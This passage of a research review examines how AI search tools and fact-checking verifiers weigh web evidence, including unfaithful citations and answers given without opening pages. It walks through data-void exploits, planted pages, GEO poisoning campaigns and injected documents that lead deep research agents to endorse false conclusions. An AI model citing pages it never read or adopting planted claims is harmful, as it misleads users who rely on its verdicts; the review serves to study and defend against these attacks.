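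To measure how common the problem was, annotators examined 100 real-world claims with their search results. The snippets contained enough information to settle the claim in 46% of cases, and the full documents did in 82%. When annotators had to work out the verdict themselves, they were right 40% of the time with snippets and 71% with documents. Although there were seven labels to choose from, someone who always answered "false" would probably have done about as well as the people with snippets, because "false" is the correct label for about 42% of the dataset's test claims.

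Models that can open web pages often answer without doing so. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. A model that relies on its memory or on an old page will give an outdated answer. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search, and it answered without opening a page in 53.6% of episodes.

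Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including the page with the right answer. The models opened none of the results in anywhere from 2.6% of episodes (gpt-oss-120b) to 76.0% (the small model qwen3-8b). Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so the search set-up matters as well as the model. The table pools all seven configurations. A citation is unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer.

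| | No page opened | Page opened but not cited | Opened page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answers | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Unfaithful citations | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The gap was largest for sports, where the open models gave stale answers 20.2% of the time when they had read only snippets and 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened. The second figure is based on just 48 answers. The snippets named the player's new club for 72% of the sports facts and the old one for 70%, so a model that read only snippets could often find one matching either answer.

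Differences between models may explain some of the gap in the table, because qwen3-8b opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate. A further test with 50 athletes who had changed clubs is better evidence that reading matters. Each claim named the athlete's old club, so accepting it counted as false support. When the open model gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the prompt contained the athlete's Wikipedia page, it accepted none. Reading helped qwen3-8b less. It accepted 16 of 49 false claims with search and 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

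However, snippets are often good enough. With its own search, Luna judged 97.5% of claims correctly, despite opening no page in more than half of all its episodes. The risk lies mostly in snippets that are out of date or lack context, which may not be apparent from the snippet itself.

One of Luna's failures also shows why a good publisher isn't enough. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's website, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article from the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. PayPal is about the best possible source on its own chief executive, and the article was presumably right when it appeared. To judge reliability, a verifier needs to know when a page was written as well as who wrote it. Someone who opens the page can look for a date, a byline and references,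 but a snippet has little room for them. In Hu and colleagues' English dataset, the average snippet had 37 words and the average document 544.

### Accurate citations of unsuitable sources

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a citation reports a page correctly but the page is a poor source. They asked ten search-augmented models 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and scored 761,495 of the resulting citations.

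A language model scored each citation for fidelity by comparing the citing sentence with the page. To score suitability, it classified the question's subject and the type of source, then looked up the combination in a table that experts had checked. A personal blog therefore scores lower on a medical question than on a question about cooking. 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity and 27.1% on suitability. On a third test, whether the page's purpose suited the question, 5.1% of citations failed. An advertisement cited to answer a factual question would fail this test.

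Seo and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of failure are independent, because the share of citations that failed on all three (0.42%) equals the product of the three rates. Judging by their other figures, about 6.6% of citations both misreported the page and used an unsuitable source, slightly less than the 8.3% expected if the two were independent. About three quarters of the citations to unsuitable sources therefore reported them faithfully, and would pass a check that only compares the sentence with the page.

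Some models were much better on one score than the other. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but failed on fidelity 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku's rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. Differences between providers explained most of the variation in citation quality, which suggests that the search system behind a model strongly influences which sources it cites.

The 27.1% is based on the type of source, not on whether the cited page was accurate, so an accurate blog post by a doctor can fail. But Seo and colleagues couldn't retrieve the pages for 37% of the citations, many of them on forums, so the share of unsuitable sources among all citations is probably higher.

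### Do models use information about the source?

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that relevance persuades models most, but they did not show the models the sources. They gave models a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and two paragraphs from real websites with opposite answers. They then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the model's choice. Making a paragraph more obviously relevant to the question made it much more persuasive, even when its content stayed almost the same. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference or made the paragraph less persuasive.

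The study tested models from 2023, including Llama 2 and an early GPT-4. They weren't given the web address or publication date, and were instructed to use only the text provided. So the study is good evidence that those models gave too much weight to relevance, but it can't show whether they would have discounted text identified as coming from a poor source.

For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had labelled true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. For 611 of the claims, GPT-4 found pages supporting each answer. One of these claims was that Paul Pogba had retired from international football over comments by President Macron. The results included a BBC page and a conflicting one from Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site lists as untrustworthy.

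Three open models then answered each question from the five most relevant paragraphs. Without information about the sources, Llama 3.1 answered 71.4% of the questions correctly, Mistral 77.6% and Qwen 2 78.4%. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so always answering "no" would have scored 79.5%, higher than all three models.

Next, Ge and colleagues added a description of each source's record, based on expert ratings where these existed. Accuracy rose to 73.2% for Llama, 79.9% for Mistral and 79.2% for Qwen. The paper mentions a 10-point improvement in F1 for Llama, but adding only this information to an otherwise unchanged prompt raised its F1 by about 2 points. So the models did use credibility information, but it helped only slightly. Ranking paragraphs partly by credibility lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.1 points, probably because the most credible pages didn't always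 address the claim.

People had trouble with the same material. Four researchers each answered ten of the questions and got about half right, with or without the ratings. The test was too small to show whether the ratings help people, but it suggests that conflicting pages are hard to sort out even for readers who know something about the problem.

Models show clearer preferences when the contrast between sources is obvious. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on invented people, buildings and organisations. Each prompt contained two tables attributed to different types of invented source, with conflicting values for one detail, such as a date of birth. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source.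 But repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

Real websites' names don't usually reveal how reliable they are. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in a particular country and year. They then told each model that a news site had given a different answer and asked again. The 132 news sites varied separately in reliability and popularity. The models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. Popularity had roughly twice the effect of reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models, up to GPT-5, were no better at taking reliability into account, but simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source first.

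The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Schuster and colleagues' test, the names showed that one source was a civil registry and the other an anonymous account, whereas judging the sources in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test required knowledge of a particular site's record. Their test may also be a little harsh. A news site has no special expertise on teacher numbers decades ago, and the site gave no reasons for its answer, so there may have been little cause to treat a good site very differently from a bad one.

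*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found in September 2026 that chatbots tended to cite more authoritative domains than their search results contained on average. It measured authority by Tranco rank, which is based on a site's popularity, so the result would look the same if the chatbots simply preferred well-known names.

Medium-credibility sources may be the hardest to judge. In pilot experiments for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on invented websites, models struggled to tell these sources from better and worse ones. The main tests used only high- and low-credibility sites, but a verifier on the open web can't exclude everything in between.

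### Evidence that looks rigorous

If the judge has no information about the author, it may look for signs of care in the text, such as a method or precise figures. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models detect figures that can't be right. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, received workplace messages in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three and supported its estimate with a method and statistics.

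Some of the statistics were impossible. One 95% confidence interval was 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, when it should have been more than 3 points wide. Models identified this flaw in at least 95% of cases when they reviewed the claim alone, but the prompt asked for a statistical review, and they also criticised every valid claim. They mostly failed to discount the flawed claim when it appeared among other sources. Across all the scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a source's method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

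Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Opus 4.5 was more selective. On a scale where 0 means the model follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the one that disagrees, the instruction lowered Opus's score from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. The other five models' scores fell about equally in both cases. So at least one recent model can tell good evidence from bad among several sources if the prompt tells it to check.

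False evidence can be free of detectable mistakes. For *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues built 4,800 false claims from news articles, fabricated evidence for each, and asked several models how strongly they believed the claims on a scale from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average was 1.94 without evidence. A first draft of the evidence lowered it to 1.72, so the model didn't accept all the evidence it was given. After three rounds of revision to remove obvious conflicts with known facts, the evidence raised the average to 3.91. A single item of evidence produced much of the effect. Across the models, belief rose by 93% on average, although percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

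The models may not have been wrong to change their answers. Expert reviewers judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and the models had no search tool to look for counter-evidence. A person who saw only this evidence might have believed the claims too. When evidence is fabricated this carefully, reading it more closely won't help much, and the judge needs to know where it came from. Warnings about the apparent intent behind the evidence lowered GPT-5's average to between 2.81 and 3.51, depending on which model wrote them. But all the evidence in this test was fabricated, so the test can't show whether similar warnings would also make a model doubt genuine evidence.

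### When the content is enough

A passage that matches a specific claim can be strong evidence even if its author is unknown. Most people who write about a chemist's prizes aren't trying to mislead anyone, and someone who gets a prize wrong is unlikely to name the same prize and year as the chatbot.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a matching snippet supports a claim. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding such a page if the claim is true divided by the chance if it is false. Suppose the judge initially thinks it equally likely that Orvik did or didn't win the prize. If a search would find a page saying she won 60% of the time if she had, but only 2% of the time if she hadn't, the ratio is 30 and the page raises the probability that she won to 97%. If the error is easy to make or copy, a search could find a page with the identical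 snippet 20% of the time even if she hadn't won. The ratio would then be only 3, and the probability 75%.

The argument from honest authors is weak because a search engine doesn't pick pages at random. In the earlier example, 40 pages mention Orvik. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly crediting her with the prize, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A search for the claim's own words would probably rank such a page first, so the verifier may read a mistaken page even if nearly all authors are careful.

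Judging pages by status can also mislead, because a rating describes a publisher's average record, and a low-status page can be right about a particular claim. Walters and colleagues took the athletes' current clubs from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and used Wikidata as a second check. PayPal's own website, by contrast, led Luna to the wrong CEO. An amateur historian with a photograph of the 1987 award ceremony would be a better source on the Halden Prize than a national newspaper that had copied the name from somewhere else.

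A model can also compare a passage with what it already knows. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer and larger models were better at this, changing their answers more when the new figure was closer to the truth. But models used outside information best on question sets where their first answers were already most accurate. The judge would know less about a little-known chemist to compare with the profile, so its verdict would depend more on whether the profile's author knew the subject.

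## Can a single planted page get a false claim accepted?

Nobody has had a reason to deny a newly invented story, so if one page asserts it, a verifier that searches the web may find one source in favour and none against. Under VeriScore's definition, that is enough for a verdict of "supported".

The Orvik claim is easier to check than a claim about an invented award, because the Halden Prize is real and its list of laureates names someone else. If the chatbot had instead credited her with the "Solvane Medal", which doesn't exist, no list of medallists could contradict the claim. A verifier that found nothing about the medal would probably return "not enough evidence", which is a reasonable verdict. But if someone had published a page about the medal and its winners, that page might be the verifier's only evidence, and the verdict would probably be "supported".

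### Why new falsehoods lack counter-evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that most misinformation has the advantage that no existing source directly contradicts it. One of their examples is the claim that producing the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Credible outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, no one had written that making the vaccine *wouldn't* kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

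Glockner and colleagues examined how two American fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact and Snopes, had refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that a text-based system couldn't handle, such as claims about manipulated images. Of the other 75, the fact-checkers had refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source didn't support it or wasn't credible, for example because it was satire. For five, they pointed out only that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim.

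A verifier that receives only the text of a claim will have trouble doing what the fact-checkers did in those 49 cases. The shark claim is based on squalene but doesn't mention it, so a verifier without that information can't use a page about squalene to refute the claim. A claim invented by a chatbot is even harder to trace, because it may have no source. That leaves the verifier with direct counter-evidence, or the argument that someone would have written about the claim if it were true. A single planted page undermines that argument because the claim no longer lacks coverage.

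The 27% applies to claims that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, so it isn't an estimate for false claims in general. If a chatbot gets a well-known person's year of birth wrong, for example, a biography can refute it. Glockner and colleagues were also describing the systems of 2022, which compared a claim with passages on the same subject. A current agent can run many searches and might trace some claims to their source.

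### Benchmarks with the answers already online

Benchmarks can hide the problem. Researchers need to know which claims in a benchmark are false, and the easiest way to know is to collect claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. By then the fact-check is usually online, so a verifier with web search can find it and copy the verdict. Glockner and colleagues use the term "leaked evidence" for information that existed only after someone had checked the claim.

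MultiFC is a large dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. An automatic search for web addresses and phrases that signal leaked evidence flagged 69.7% of the 16,244 false claims. A manual check found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. These rates suggest that about 77% of the false claims came with leaked evidence.

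The unflagged claims give a better idea of what a verifier would find before anyone has published a fact-check. Of the 100, only 15 had refuting evidence that hadn't leaked. Forty had evidence that *supported* the false claim, and in 35 of these cases the evidence was itself misinformation. (The other five claims had become true later.)

Glockner and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search snippets, without the claims. It was right 59.2% of the time when the snippets included leaked evidence and 23.0% when they didn't. Since the model never saw the claims, it was mostly learning to recognise fact-checks.

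Other benchmarks avoid leaks by using artificial false claims, which researchers often make by altering true ones. But altering a true claim almost guarantees that counter-evidence exists. FEVER includes the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network, and an ordinary article about the Spanish-language network refutes it. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets. Six had no real misinformation, and none of the other ten had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to settle the claims. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can reject a fabrication on the day it appears.

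### Data voids

Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, define a data void as a search term for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it. But most of the first page came from weather and directory sites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country, so a new website about the town would have had little competition.

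A void can also appear suddenly. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search results cut the headline off after "Murders", so an article about a rumour looked like confirmation of it. A verifier that read only titles and snippets would have seen the same apparent confirmation.

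Golebiewski and boyd point out that removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, because new ones can easily replace them unless someone publishes something better. They focused mainly on manipulation and prejudice, but a verifier can encounter a data void when neither is involved, for example when it checks a chatbot's claim about someone as obscure as Orvik.

### An experiment with 56 invented topics

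In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how AI search tools respond to a planted page. They invented 56 harmless topics and published one page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another described "algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off. Other pages gave an obsolete term a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea (two-factor authentication became "dual-proof login") or supported an invented conspiracy, such as governments using 5G towers to move people to rural areas.

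Before publishing the pages, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied 17 of them and related the other six to existing concepts. Twenty-five days after publication, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 responses. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page for some of their content, five used its content without citing it, and seven only listed the link.

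Visibility made the biggest difference. High-visibility pages were on an established website, medium-visibility pages were on new sites that Google had indexed, and low-visibility pages were on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own. The table shows the share of responses in which the planted page appeared.

| System | High visibility (20 topics) | Medium visibility (21 topics) | Low visibility (15 topics) |
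|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.3% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% |
| All three | 56.1% | 29.1% | 0% |

Leaving out the low-visibility pages raises the overall figure from 31% to 42.3%. Of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility, 33 appeared in at least one response.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three systems overall and concluded that users can't protect themselves much by choosing a different one. But the table shows that Gemini's responses included high-visibility pages about twice as often as ChatGPT's, and medium-visibility pages only a third as often. The statistical analysis assumed that visibility had the same effect in every system, so it couldn't detect this difference. The choice of system may matter a lot for a particular page, even if the differences cancel out on average.

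The planted page appeared in 33.9% of responses to excited questions, 31.0% to neutral ones and 28.0% to sceptical ones, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The topic mattered more than the user's tone, with pages tied to a recent event appearing in 49% of responses and pages about conspiracies in 19%. Guerra and colleagues suggest that recent pages may have an advantage in search and that loaded questions may make models more cautious, but they didn't test either idea.

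Adding two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question raised the share of responses in which the page appeared from 31.0% to 38.7%. This is another example of query echo, and an atomic claim usually contains more such details than a user's question does.

### Pages written for AI search tools

Businesses have long used search engine optimisation (SEO) to make their pages rank higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) similarly aims to get AI search tools to retrieve and cite a page. Both can produce weak sources, because companies have a reason to publish flattering claims about what they sell.

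In a separate test, Guerra and colleagues gave ChatGPT 282 difficult research questions that came with lists of relevant web pages, and recorded which pages it retrieved and cited. Pages that used technical terms accurately had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval and 1.7 times the odds of citation. The figures were 2.1 and 1.2 for pages with statistics near the top, and 1.3 and 1.2 for pages with inline references. An early summary was associated with more citations but not with more retrieval. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO tactic, and fluent prose were both associated with less retrieval.

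These are correlations in ordinary web pages. A page with statistics may do better because it contains the information needed to answer the question, not because the numbers themselves influence the model. In the main experiment, 46 of the planted pages had five of the features that seemed to help, and ten had none of them. The features made no significant difference, although the experiment could rule out only large effects. This is probably because a page needs such features to compete with other pages on the same topic, and these pages had few competitors.

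### Appearing in an answer is not endorsement

Guerra and colleagues counted a planted page as successful whenever it appeared in a response, even if the response cast doubt on it. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or hedge, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 responses, repeated something from the page without a warning.

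Sceptical questions helped more here. Warnings accompanied 41% of the planted content in responses to sceptical questions, compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones. This is a drawback of neutral wording, which is otherwise a good way for verifiers to avoid slanting the search.

Even the 22% isn't a rate of false support, because many of the questions asked what an invented term meant, and a response that explains a term isn't necessarily endorsing a false statement about the world. The page about "dual-proof login" included invented details, but the basic idea it described is real. A system that has to decide whether a specific claim is true might be more careful than a chatbot explaining a term. But a verifier that reports only "supported" or "unsupported" can't warn that it found just one source, as a chatbot can.

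### A hot-dog contest and a smart wristband

Two cases from 2026 suggest that invented facts can spread to AI answers quickly. In the first, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours. The topic was close to a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's record of search interest in it as a flat line.

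A second journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take the title by publishing an article about a later contest that she had supposedly won. The AI tool she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages were by then repeating his ranking, including his own BBC article, even though it explained that the ranking was false.

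Germain chose a silly topic on purpose, but he also found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance. He mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

In the other case, reporters for a consumer-rights programme shown on Chinese state television on 15 March 2026 invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and an implausibly long battery life. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that they submitted more than a dozen promotional articles to a commercial GEO service, and that two AI models were recommending the wristband within hours. According to China Media Project (2026), the material included reviews by invented customers and experts. TechRepublic's *China Probe* adds that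 both chatbots, which the programme didn't name, ranked the Apollo-9 among the top choices. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected, which doesn't rule out an effect on search.

The wristband case differs from Guerra and colleagues' experiment in two ways. It used many pages that seemed to confirm one another, so it doesn't show what one page can do. And according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), the chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 to users who hadn't asked about it and were simply looking for a smart wristband. The web has plenty of pages about smart wristbands, so the chatbot had other products to recommend. But it had no evidence that the Apollo-9 was fake, because reviewers of real wristbands had no reason to say it didn't exist.

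Journalists set up both cases to demonstrate a weakness, and neither report gives a success rate over many attempts. The cases are good evidence that a planted page can get a false claim accepted, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Why chatbots did better on state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a more encouraging result. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots about 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Each chatbot got two questions per narrative, one neutral and one worded as if the narrative were true.

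On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the premise. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above search results did worse than chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives most of the time.

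A response counted as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so some failures were muddled rather than completely wrong. In one, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

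The result was probably better mainly because there was counter-evidence to these falsehoods. All 15 had spread on both websites and social media, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of each. News outlets had presumably covered many of the underlying events too. In Glockner and colleagues' terms, some of the evidence may have leaked from fact-checks. That is acceptable in a test of what users see when they ask about well-known propaganda, but it makes the test less informative about newly invented stories.

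Other research supports this explanation. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were common. A 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, linked the appearance of Kremlin-aligned sites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than to the volume of propaganda.

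However, the two experiments differ in other ways. NPR measured whether chatbots corrected a falsehood, while Guerra and colleagues measured whether a page appeared. Models may also be less likely to accept political propaganda than a claim about red aircraft, and the invented conspiracies did appear less often than the other topics. A fair test would keep the topic the same and vary only the amount of reliable content about it. Guerra and colleagues consider this difficult, partly because it could mean planting falsehoods about subjects such as vaccines.

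### Long reports and endorsed conclusions

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, endorse false conclusions. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the web. The tests covered two open-source agent frameworks, each with three language models. They counted a report as an endorsement only if it adopted the false conclusion as its own, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

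No report reached the false conclusion without the added documents. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. Additional pages that appear to agree, as in the wristband case, may therefore have less effect than the first. For Google's own agent, Gemini Deep Research, however, the figure rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. But Zhu and colleagues had to supply its documents as local files, which it may have given more weight than pages it found itself.

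Counter-evidence on the web protects a system only if the system looks for it. These agents could have found such evidence, so they weren't in a data void. Zhu and colleagues had confirmed that each conclusion was false, either because authoritative evidence contradicted it or because official records showed that something it relied on didn't exist. They also kept only documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents. Those three could therefore recognise the documents as misleading when that was their task, but they often accepted the same kind of material when writing a report.

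A verifier has an advantage because its only task is to check the claim. NPR asked the chatbots directly about each false narrative, which may be another reason they did well. But a verifier that searches once has fewer chances to find counter-evidence than an agent that keeps searching.

The source's apparent status affected the results too. False conclusions succeeded 61.0% of the time when the document looked like a scientific paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Attributing the paper to a less authoritative institution lowered the rate to 46.2%. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered, as the rate was 66.2% at the top and 64.5% at the bottom. Position mattered much more for Xiao and Yu's agents, probably because they could open so few documents.

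Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them partway through, and 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. Zhu and colleagues think further research gives an agent the chance to find something that challenges or displaces the false material. A verifier that gives its verdict after one search is closest to the last group, because it does no further research after it finds the planted page.

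## How much of the evidence that search tools return is written by AI?

Most AI-written pages aren't published to deceive anyone. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched for websites whose text is mostly AI-written and found many run by plumbers, clinics and other small businesses. Others make their money from advertising. One group of 18 sites, on subjects such as recipes and lifestyle, had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author.

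Sites like these are weak sources if nobody who knows the subject has checked the text. But whether AI wrote a page, whether the page is low in quality and whether it is false are separate questions. If the Halden Prize committee had a model turn its records into a web page, the page would be AI-written but reliable. A careless profile may still get the year right, and a human reporter could have named the wrong laureate in 1987. Most available figures cover only how many pages AI wrote, which is easier to measure than quality or truth but less useful to a verifier.

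### An audit of four AI search tools

In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. A script extracted the text of 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are shares of all the pages each tool cited, including those whose text the script couldn't extract, so the comparable overall share is 11.6%, not 16%. Measured the same way, the share was highest for health questions (16.3%) and lowest for politics (11.1%).

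Most of the pages flagged as AI-generated came from sites that the tools rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Pangram flagged 15 of the 1,180 Wikipedia pages it checked, but all 62 pages from iere.org and all 28 from Factually, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool.

### How a detector labels a page

Pangram is a neural network classifier trained on a large collection of human-written and AI-generated texts. It gives each page one of four labels, from "unlikely AI" to "highly likely AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos counted the top two labels as AI-generated. They left out 283 pages labelled "possibly AI", because that label could mean either that a person and a model had written the page together or that the classification was uncertain. Even a confident label doesn't show how much a person contributed.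 For example, a scientist's page might be flagged because she had a chatbot correct her English. None of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

The AI-text detector Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts from before 2022 and all 200 texts by recent models. But it classified as human-written 31.4% of 105 recent articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated text. Nobody had confirmed that AI wrote every one of these articles, so Pangram may have been right about some. However, a second detector, GPTZero, flagged ten of the articles that Pangram had passed, which suggests that Pangram missed at least some AI-generated articles.

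These tests allow a rough correction. If a detector flags a share *F* of pages, with a false-alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, the true share is

*p* = (*F* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*).

If the detector misses 31.4% of AI text and never flags human text, the audit's 16% becomes 23%. The detector flagged none of the 200 human texts it was tested on, but its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.5%, which would lower the result to about 22%. The correction assumes that AI text on the cited pages is as hard to detect as it was in the 105 articles, which nobody has tested.

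A detector's error rate on clean text can be badly wrong for ordinary web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to flag only 1% of human-written benchmark texts. It then flagged 1,593 (7.9%) of 20,100 web pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so the sites' templates may have triggered them. The commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of the same pages. The audit used Pangram's commercial service, so its 16% probably includes few false alarms.

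Detectors also go out of date. He and Govindan used Binoculars, an open detector that measures roughly how predictable a text is to a language model. AI text has tended to be more predictable than human text. Their system wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which appears often in training data. When they generated test sites with models from 2026, the system missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In a smaller test, Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from a website builder whose new sites Binoculars had also missed.

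### Pages that the script couldn't read

The audit has no text for 7,112 pages, or 27% of those cited. Some were PDFs, videos or images, and others were inaccessible or no longer online. The share of all cited pages that Pangram would flag is therefore between 11.6%, if it flagged none of these pages, and 38.7%, if it flagged all of them.

The lower end of this range is more plausible. Many PDFs are official reports or academic papers, which are less likely to be AI-written than the average web page. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. If reputable sites also blocked the audit's script, the pages it missed were mainly human-written. The missing pages probably make 16% too high as an estimate for everything the tools cite, while the detector's failure to catch some AI-written pages makes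 it too low. The audit doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Search results and the wider web

Many verifiers read an ordinary search engine's results rather than a chatbot's citations. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries through Bing in 2025 and examined the sites in the top 20 results. They judged each site by the spread of scores that the AI-text detector Binoculars gave 15 of its pages, so that a mistake on one page made little difference. Of the 18,169 sites with enough suitable text, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The true shares are probably higher, because Binoculars misses text from newer models. Graphite, a search-marketing agency, estimated in *How Does AI-Generated Content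 Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* that 14% of articles ranking in Google were AI-generated.

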